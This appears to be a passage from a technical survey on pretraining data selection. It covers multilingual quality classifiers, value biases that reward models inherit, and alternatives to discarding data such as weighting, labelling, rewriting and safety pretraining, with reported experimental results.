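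Most languages have no quality classifier of their own, so researchers have tried to reuse the English ones. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, describe an October 2026 method that relies on multilingual embeddings. The team built two versions:

1. For the English-only version, a small network learned to predict a page's FineWeb-Edu score from its embedding, using English pages. It then scored pages in other languages directly.
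2. For the multilingual version, a language model also translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored the translations. The network learned to predict those scores from the original pages.

The team kept the top 10% of pages in each language and trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, in English and 20 other languages. The table shows six of the nine test results and the average over all nine.

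| Test | No classifier | English-only version | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.4 |
| ARC (school science, English) | 38.8 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| OpenBookQA (school science, English) | 31.8 | 36.8 | 37.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations, English) | 54.3 | 52.8 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag, translated | 38.9 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Global-MMLU (exam questions, many languages) | 27.4 | 29.3 | 29.9 |
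| INCLUDE (regional exam questions) | 28.2 | 29.5 | 29.1 |

Even the English-only version beat the data without a classifier by 2.3 points, but about two thirds of that gain comes from ARC and OpenBookQA, two English tests. The gains in other languages are smaller, mostly between one and three points.

In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to select French pages. A model trained on these pages averaged 41.5, compared with 40.9 when the classifier was trained on French and 39.5 when no classifier was used. The 0.6-point difference between the two classifiers is within the noise, since changing the random sample used to train a classifier could move the French average by 0.8 points.

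A classifier trained without any French examples did about as well as one trained on French. The experiment cannot separate two possible explanations. The classifier may have learned to recognise a general kind of quality, such as dense information and clear logic, as Turki's team first hoped. Or it may have learned to recognise the formatting of Wikipedia articles and pairs of instructions and answers, which the reference texts in every language include.

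### What tests of local knowledge can detect

A filter built on English standards might remove pages about local life in other countries. Sabolčec's team tested for this by training separate models in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese and evaluating them on the INCLUDE benchmark. The models averaged 35.3% with the English-only filter, 36.0% with the multilingual filter, and 35.3% with a classifier that Turki's team built using reference texts in many languages.

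With a larger model of 8 billion parameters, the English-only version scored 59.3% on CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs in different countries. The multilingual version scored 61.6%, and the classifier by Turki's team scored 61.4%. The model had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, and the filters affected only the last 63 billion, less than 1% of the total. The test could therefore show only a small part of what a filter might do over a whole training run. The results for single countries are even less certain. For France, one answer out of 14 would account for the difference between 64.3% and 57.1%.

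Sabolčec's team concludes that adapting a classifier to other languages does not itself add a regional or cultural bias, as long as the English classifier and the embeddings are unbiased. That condition is doubtful because the FineWeb-Edu instructions base a page's score on how useful it would be for teaching schoolchildren, and a page about a village festival could score badly by that standard in any language.

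The reference texts can also make the tests easier. Turki's team includes questions from INCLUDE and a multilingual version of MMLU in its reference pool, then uses both as tests. Higher test scores may come partly from the filter finding more pages formatted like exam questions.

Keeping more text can improve a model's local knowledge. When Turki's team raised the share of French text it kept from 10% to 15%, the INCLUDE score rose from 42.2% to 47.3%, while the average over all tests rose by only 1.5 points. The result comes from a single pair of runs, but it suggests that the stricter cut-off had removed useful regional content.

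All these tests cover only facts that somebody thought to ask about. A model can learn those facts from a few pages, so it may answer correctly even if a filter removed most of the local news or nearly everything in a regional dialect. To detect such losses, a developer has to compare the kept and rejected pages directly, by region, subject and language variety.

### Values inherited from the base model

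Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it may start with that model's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a January 2026 paper, tested this on ten leading reward models. Six were built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. The test had four steps:

1. Take words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".
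2. Ask for the best thing in the world in 27 different ways, for example "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and for the worst thing in 27 ways.
3. Have each reward model score each word as the answer.
4. Rank the words by score, and compare the typical ranks of agency and communion words.

For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the question about the worst thing in the world. The differences were of medium size. The ten highest-scoring answers of the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

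The team found the same difference in the language models underneath. To compare two language models, it gave each possible answer the score

½ × (p_L + p_G) × (log p_L − log p_G)

where p_L and p_G are the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to the answer. If Llama gives a word a probability of 0.5 and Gemma gives it 0.1, the score is 0.3 × log 5, or 0.48. The first factor keeps the score near zero for words that neither model would ever produce. Out of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for one pair of models, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models that the team compared.

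### How much preference data reduces the gap

Christian's team then trained its own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed about the same. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap. The team estimates that it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome most of the difference.

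That number may not apply to other models. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. Training on 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between them and either of the other two groups. Two published reward models still differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

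Strong evidence shows that the base model affects these scores, but it comes from one-word answers to "What is the greatest thing ever?", which are very different from ordinary training data. Two reward models that rank "Freedom" and "Love" differently might still give the highest score to the same explanation of why a radiator is cold.

### From base model to corpus and back

The worry is that these preferences could pass from one generation of models to the next. A base model shapes a reward model, the reward model selects a corpus, the corpus shapes the next base model, and the cycle repeats. The table separates what researchers have measured from what they would have to assume.

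| Link | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to reward model | Christian and colleagues found different rankings of value words after training on the same comparisons | That the difference also affects the scores of long responses |
| Reward model to corpus | Reward models trained in different ways select different responses from the same pool | That a Llama-based model would select more text about achievement and less about relationships |
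| Corpus to next model | Feng's team passed on a model's preference for owls by letting it choose among human-written answers | That an ordinary quality filter would change a model's values in pretraining |

The first link has the best evidence. The evidence for the third comes from pairs that researchers chose deliberately, so it shows only that the effect is possible. The second link is the weakest, because document classifiers, not reward models, usually select web pages. The judge models that some classifiers imitate are also pretrained language models, but Christian's team did not test whether a judge's preferences affect its ratings of educational value.

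To test for this feedback loop, researchers could start with two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, and have each select data from the same pool. They would then train two otherwise identical language models on the two selections, build new reward models on top of them, and measure the agency and communion gap again. If the gap grew from round to round, that would show the loop exists. Christian's team measured only the first step. In their image-generator experiments, Wei, Xie and colleagues used a formula to update the preferences instead of training a new scorer.

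Even if every link in the loop holds, more preference data, fresh text from other sources, or scorers built on different base models could weaken it. If a Gemma-based scorer selected data for a Llama model, their biases would oppose each other, while a scorer from the model's own family would be more likely to reinforce the model's existing biases.

### The case for an explicit score

A corpus built without a quality score would still favour some writers over others. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is unavoidable, since nobody can collect a random sample of everything people write, and they also describe biases in sources that developers choose by hand. Most of Wikipedia's text comes from a small number of editors, few of whom live in rural areas. In a copy of the Reddit-based collection used for GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents.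 A developer who trained only on such sources would inherit their biases and have no score to inspect.

Outsiders can test an explicit score for bias. Gururangan's team could study the GPT-3 filter because OpenAI had described how it worked, and Zhou's team could measure the language gap because anyone can run the reward models. Once a bias is measured, a developer can adjust the scores, set a separate threshold for each group, or reserve part of the corpus for texts that the filter tends to reject. Bias is harder to measure and correct when people pick sources by habit and keep no record of what they left out.

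Audits are limited by the need to know who wrote a text, information that web pages rarely include. The school study used the school's location as a stand-in for the students' backgrounds, and Gururangan's team warns that tracking authors' demographics on a large scale would amount to surveillance. Dialect is easier to detect from the text itself, but a program that detects it will also make mistakes.

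Developers also have to decide what result would be fair. Passing rural and urban newspapers at equal rates would keep their proportions the same as in the original pool, which may already contain far less rural writing. Giving them equal shares of the corpus would require loosening the standard for one group or repeating its texts. A developer who wants a model to understand African American English but answer mostly in standard English might keep a lot of the dialect in the pretraining data and much less in the fine-tuning responses.

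## Weighting, labelling or rewriting instead of discarding

A developer can keep low-scoring texts in a corpus and use the scores to decide how often each text appears in training, how strongly the model learns from it, which label goes in front of it, or whether a language model rewrites it first. The model can then still learn from texts that the scorer underrates, such as those in dialect or an informal style.

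### Sampling and weighting by score

With score-based sampling, the chance of drawing text i from a pool of n texts is

q_i = h(s_i) / (h(s_1) + … + h(s_n))

where s_i is the text's score and h is any function that is never negative. QuRating's sampling rule uses h(s) = e^(s/τ). A filter also fits the formula, with h equal to 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it, so Xu and colleagues treat selection as a special case of weighting. Suppose three texts score 1, 0 and −1. With h(s) = e^s, they make up 67%, 24% and 9% of the draws. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep only the first.

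Loss weighting trains on every text but multiplies each text's loss by its weight:

loss = q_1 × loss_1 + … + q_n × loss_n

Sampling produces the same update on average as weighting, so the two differ mainly in how much computation they use. Weighting processes a text in full even if its weight is close to zero, whereas sampling rarely draws that text.

Weighting can also be applied to units smaller than a document. *MuCPT* (2025), a paper on a model for music-related text, weights single tokens. A token counts for less in training if it is poorly predicted by a reference model trained on wiki pages about singers and songs. This reduces the influence of stray menu text and typing errors, but also of facts missing from the reference model's own training data.

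Weights can depend on a text's origin as well as its quality. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages whose developers gave machine-written translations and rewrites a lower weight in most of its continued pretraining and left them out of the highest-quality data.

Soft weights can still eliminate a kind of text over many rounds. If each model trained only on the previous model's output, sampled with weights h(s) = e^s, the odds would shift exactly as they do under repeated selection by preference.

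### How labels work

Labelled training, also called conditional training, puts a high-quality or low-quality label before each text. The model learns to predict the text that follows each label, and the developer supplies the high-quality label when using the model.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the benefit with a formula. Without a label, the model's prediction is a mixture:

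P(next token | context) = sum over labels of P(next token | context, label) × P(label | context)

Without a label, the model has to infer from the context what kind of text it is continuing, so a few careless sentences in a prompt make a careless continuation more likely.

A perfect model given the high label and a perfect model trained on filtered data would both produce text that follows the distribution of the high-scoring texts. Real models differ because those trained with labels can also learn words, facts and grammar from the low-scoring texts. The developer can also leave the label out later, whereas undoing a filter requires more training. But if the scorer gives formal prose higher scores, the model's high-label output will still be more formal.

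### The first comparison of filtering and labels

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) directly compared filtering with labelling and other ways of using a score. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens for three separate tasks.

| Task | Training data | Score of each sentence or line |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection | Minus the probability of toxicity, from a classifier |
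| Avoid personal data | The same collection | Minus the number of names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character, from a detection program |
| Follow Python's style guide | 1.5 million Python files | Minus the number of style violations per character, from a checking program |

Despite the paper's title, none of these scores came from a model trained on people's comparisons of responses. The team compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives, where R is the score of a sentence or line and t is a threshold:

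1. **Filtering.** Drop each document whose average R does not exceed t, and repeat the remaining documents until the token budget runs out.
2. **Labelled training.** Put a "good" label before each sentence or line with R ≥ t and a "bad" label before the others. At use, start with "good" and block "bad".
3. **Unlikelihood training.** Learn the good segments as usual. For each token in a bad segment, add α × log(1 − P(token)) to the quantity that training maximises, which makes the token less likely.
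4. **Reward-weighted regression.** Multiply each segment's log probability by e^(R/β).
5. **Advantage-weighted regression.** Do the same, but first subtract the score that the model expected at each token, so that a segment counts for more if it is better than expected.

Labels reduced offensive text and personal data the most, followed by filtering. Filtering worked best for code style. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 with labels. The two regression methods, which weight the loss, reduced unwanted output only slightly and made the models clearly less capable.

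The results on capability depend on the measure. One measure was KL divergence from GPT-3, or from a similar code model for Python, where a smaller divergence suggests a more capable model. By this measure, filtering harmed capability more than any other method for personal data and code. Models trained with labels were also slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, while models trained on filtered data were worse. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, filtering matched ordinary training when models had 100 attempts at each problem, and labels did no better than filtering.

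The team also had another language model write prompts to draw out unwanted text. Models trained on labelled or filtered data usually produced the least in response, but for every method the amount kept increasing over all ten rounds of attack. Starting the labels early helped, as the personal-data score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth.

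In this comparison, the filter removed whole documents while the labels marked single sentences or lines, so part of the labels' advantage may come from marking smaller pieces of text. The same programs scored both the training data and the finished models, so the results don't show how much people would notice the improvement.

### Labels in larger models

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used labels for general quality in much larger models. The team, mostly at NVIDIA, had a judge model rate documents on five qualities, including expertise and accuracy, and turned the overall rating into one of five labels from "low" to "high". A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with labels averaged 48.7 over eight tests, compared with 43.1 for one trained without them. Only the maths and code documents, about 15% of the data, had labels.

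Models trained with labels but used without them did about as well as ordinary models, so the gain seems to come from asking for good text, not from learning more during training. Training with labels reached the same performance with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the judge's.

In one late-stage test, labels mostly reduced the damage done by further training. A 12-billion-parameter model had scored 92.1 on school maths problems after 18 trillion tokens. Further training on a maths dataset lowered this to 78.3 without labels and 87.5 with them. On HumanEval, further training on code with labels raised the score from 59.0 to 70.0.

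The team also labelled fine-tuning data, where direct ratings tended to fall within a narrow range. For one dataset, the judge compared each example with seven others. The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's choices and divided the resulting scores into five levels. The average result was 43.7 without labels, 45.4 with labels from direct ratings and 46.1 with labels from comparisons.

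These main results compare training with and without labels on the same data. They include no comparison with filtering, so they confirm that labels can work in large models, but not that labels are better than discarding low-scoring data.

A developer also has to choose the labels before training. Castillo and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing the "good" and "bad" labels with 844 features derived from another language model's internal states. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives these features through a separate input that the text cannot change. It resisted adversarial prompts better than comparable models steered with instructions or by changing their internal states.

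### Rewriting weak texts

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, describe a public NVIDIA dataset that combines scoring with rewriting. The process for weak pages has four steps:

1. Score every page with three classifiers, convert each score to a rank from 0 to 19, and take the page's highest rank.
2. Group the 20 ranks into five quality levels, based on how much a partly trained model improves when it trains on pages of each rank.
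3. Divide pages in the lowest level into short segments, and have a 12-billion-parameter model rewrite each segment in the style of Wikipedia.
4. Remove incomplete results, stock openings and very short passages, then join the rewritten segments of each page.

This turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. The team also used the same model to turn 451 billion tokens from the best pages into about 1.5 trillion tokens of condensed passages, lists of facts, and questions with answers. The full dataset also has 4.4 trillion original tokens.

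Models with 8 billion parameters were trained on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the dataset being tested. Their average score over ten tests was 57.8 with Nemotron-CC and 57.0 with DCLM. Training on a smaller selection of Nemotron-CC's best pages and their questions and answers raised the average to 60.1. These results reflect the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much rewriting contributed.

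*From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German language model, tests rewriting more directly. An 8-billion-parameter model took 84 billion tokens of text that had scored low for educational value and rewrote them as textbooks, children's textbooks or blog posts. Models trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on higher-scoring original text. The rewrites were shorter, and the report says they probably left out colloquial as well as repetitive content. Rewriting can therefore keep the facts in an informal page while removing its author's style.

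The evidence on how large the rewriting model must be is mixed. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model did not produce useful rewrites. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,000 trained models in which rewriting models above 8 billion parameters gave no better data. But it also cites REWIRE, a method that uses a 70-billion-parameter model and suggests that poor pages need a large model's reasoning. In the paper's own experiments, every rewriting method tested worked better than a dataset that a model had generated from scratch. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) notes that most such studies used English text and English tests.

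Rewriting also turns a human text into a partly machine-written one. If a model rewrote the radiator article, the article might keep the engineer's facts, but the wording would be the model's, and the model could introduce mistakes. An origin filter might then reject the article. When one model rewrites hundreds of billions of tokens, the phrases it overuses spread across the corpus. Developers can at least record which model rewrote each page and keep the original in the corpus too.

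A higher quality score doesn't prove that rewriting helped. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that Wikipedia style raises scores even when it adds no information. Training a model on the rewrites, as the German team did, is a better test.

### Judging and rewriting during pretraining

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, move the judge and the rewriter into the training process. Their method, Self-Improving Pretraining, works on short pieces of text:

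1. Split a document into an opening and the next 128 tokens.
2. Collect possible continuations, which can include the original, a rewrite by a stronger model, and up to 16 attempts by the model in training.
3. Have a judge model score them for quality, safety or factual accuracy.
4. Train the model to prefer the best continuation to the worst, or simply to imitate the best.

Early in training, the judge mostly picks the original or the rewrite. As the model improves, its own attempts win more often.

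The Meta team tested the method on a pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1, while ordinary training on the same data gave 75.5. In a separate run aimed at accuracy, the factual score rose from 42.3 to 57.6. The same judge model supplied the training scores and much of the factual evaluation, which may exaggerate that gain. But results also improved on multiple-choice questions that needed no judge, from 22.4 to 27.7 in one test.

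Training a model from scratch on rewritten continuations alone gave a safety score of 96.7, compared with 85.2 for ordinary training, but hardly improved its writing. Letting the judge choose between a rewrite and the model's own attempt gave a safety score of 97.5 and much better writing. When the team instead trained the existing model on its own single attempts without a judge, it ended up writing meaningless but harmless strings of words and symbols.

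The method changes less human text than wholesale rewriting does. The team trained the rewriter to copy safe passages exactly, and about 98% of the tokens in those passages stayed the same. The method also keeps unsafe openings, so the model practises continuing them safely. It needs more computation, because at each training step the model has to write several continuations and the judge has to compare them.

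### Harmfulness scores as a test case

Developers still delete some harmful text. Reflection's team, for example, removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from its pretraining corpus, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. But harm scores can be very inaccurate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a check of 975 documents that a classifier had given the highest harm score. Claude Opus 4.6 rated only 2.7% of them as severe and 61% as benign. If its ratings are right, deleting all 975 would remove about 595 benign documents to catch 26 severe ones.

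In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested alternatives to deletion on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5 and pretrained models on different versions of the data. They then taught every model to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on school maths. Nearly all attacks failed before the maths training, but that training weakened the refusals. The table shows how many attacks succeeded afterwards.

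| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages that had scored 1–3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages that had scored 4–5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on those refusals | 20.0% |
| Plus labels on harmful text | About 8% |

Deleting every page with a harm score above 0 made the model slightly easier to attack, though the five-point gap could partly be chance. The later improvements are larger, but they come partly from the refusals and moral lessons, which teach the desired behaviour directly, and not only from seeing harmful subjects. The labels also help when the model generates text, because a search procedure can drop the continuations most likely to lead to a harm label. When the labels were added only in fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded.

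One of the paper's examples shows what rewriting can lose. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite is a conversation between a parent and child, and its opening mentions only a postcard from "a long time ago", without the place or year.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, instead added harmful text without rewriting it. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25%. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which finds the directions in a model's internal state that separate toxic from harmless text and moves the state away from toxicity as the model writes. The table shows toxicity on one set of prompts,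 scored from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic at first but easier to correct. Weak steering barely affected its ability to predict ordinary text, while strong steering reduced that ability more than in the clean model. Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data. The models also recognised toxic text better as that share increased.

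Li, Chen and colleagues suggest an explanation. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts share directions. If toxic text is rare in training, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with those for unrelated concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. In a tiny artificial model, this overlap shrank when a rare pattern appeared more often in training. That supports the explanation but doesn't prove it accounts for the 4chan results.

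A model trained without bad examples may therefore be worse at recognising them, harder to steer away from them and less able to recover from a bad start. It also lacks any useful facts that were in the deleted pages. These results are consistent with Korbak and colleagues' finding that filtering reduces toxic output. They mainly tested models straight after pretraining, and at that stage the 4chan model was also more toxic. The benefit of keeping bad examples appeared only after another step, such as steering or fine-tuning.

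Discarding data is easier to justify when it contains dangerous technical knowledge. A model needs examples of insults to recognise them, but few people need it to know how to build a weapon. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that removing such knowledge from pretraining data is still the safer option, because safeguards added later are not robust enough. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding machine-written documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones, but it still recommends filtering especially harmful material in some cases.

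### The options compared

| Option | What it preserves | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard low scorers | Only texts above the cut-off | Scoring, and possibly too little text | Loss of rare subjects and bad examples |
| Sample by score | Some texts at most score levels | Scoring | The scorer's biases still build up over rounds |
| Weight the loss | Every text, with less influence for low scorers | Scoring, and full training computation for weak texts | New facts may count for too little |
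| Label by score | Every text, with full influence | The same, plus a label at each use | The labels may not cover what later turns out to matter |
| Rewrite weak texts | Most of their facts, if the rewriter is accurate | Generating up to hundreds of billions of tokens | New errors, lost detail and uniform style |
| Judge and rewrite during training | Original openings and the best continuations | Several attempts and judgments at each step | The model learns the judge's biases directly |
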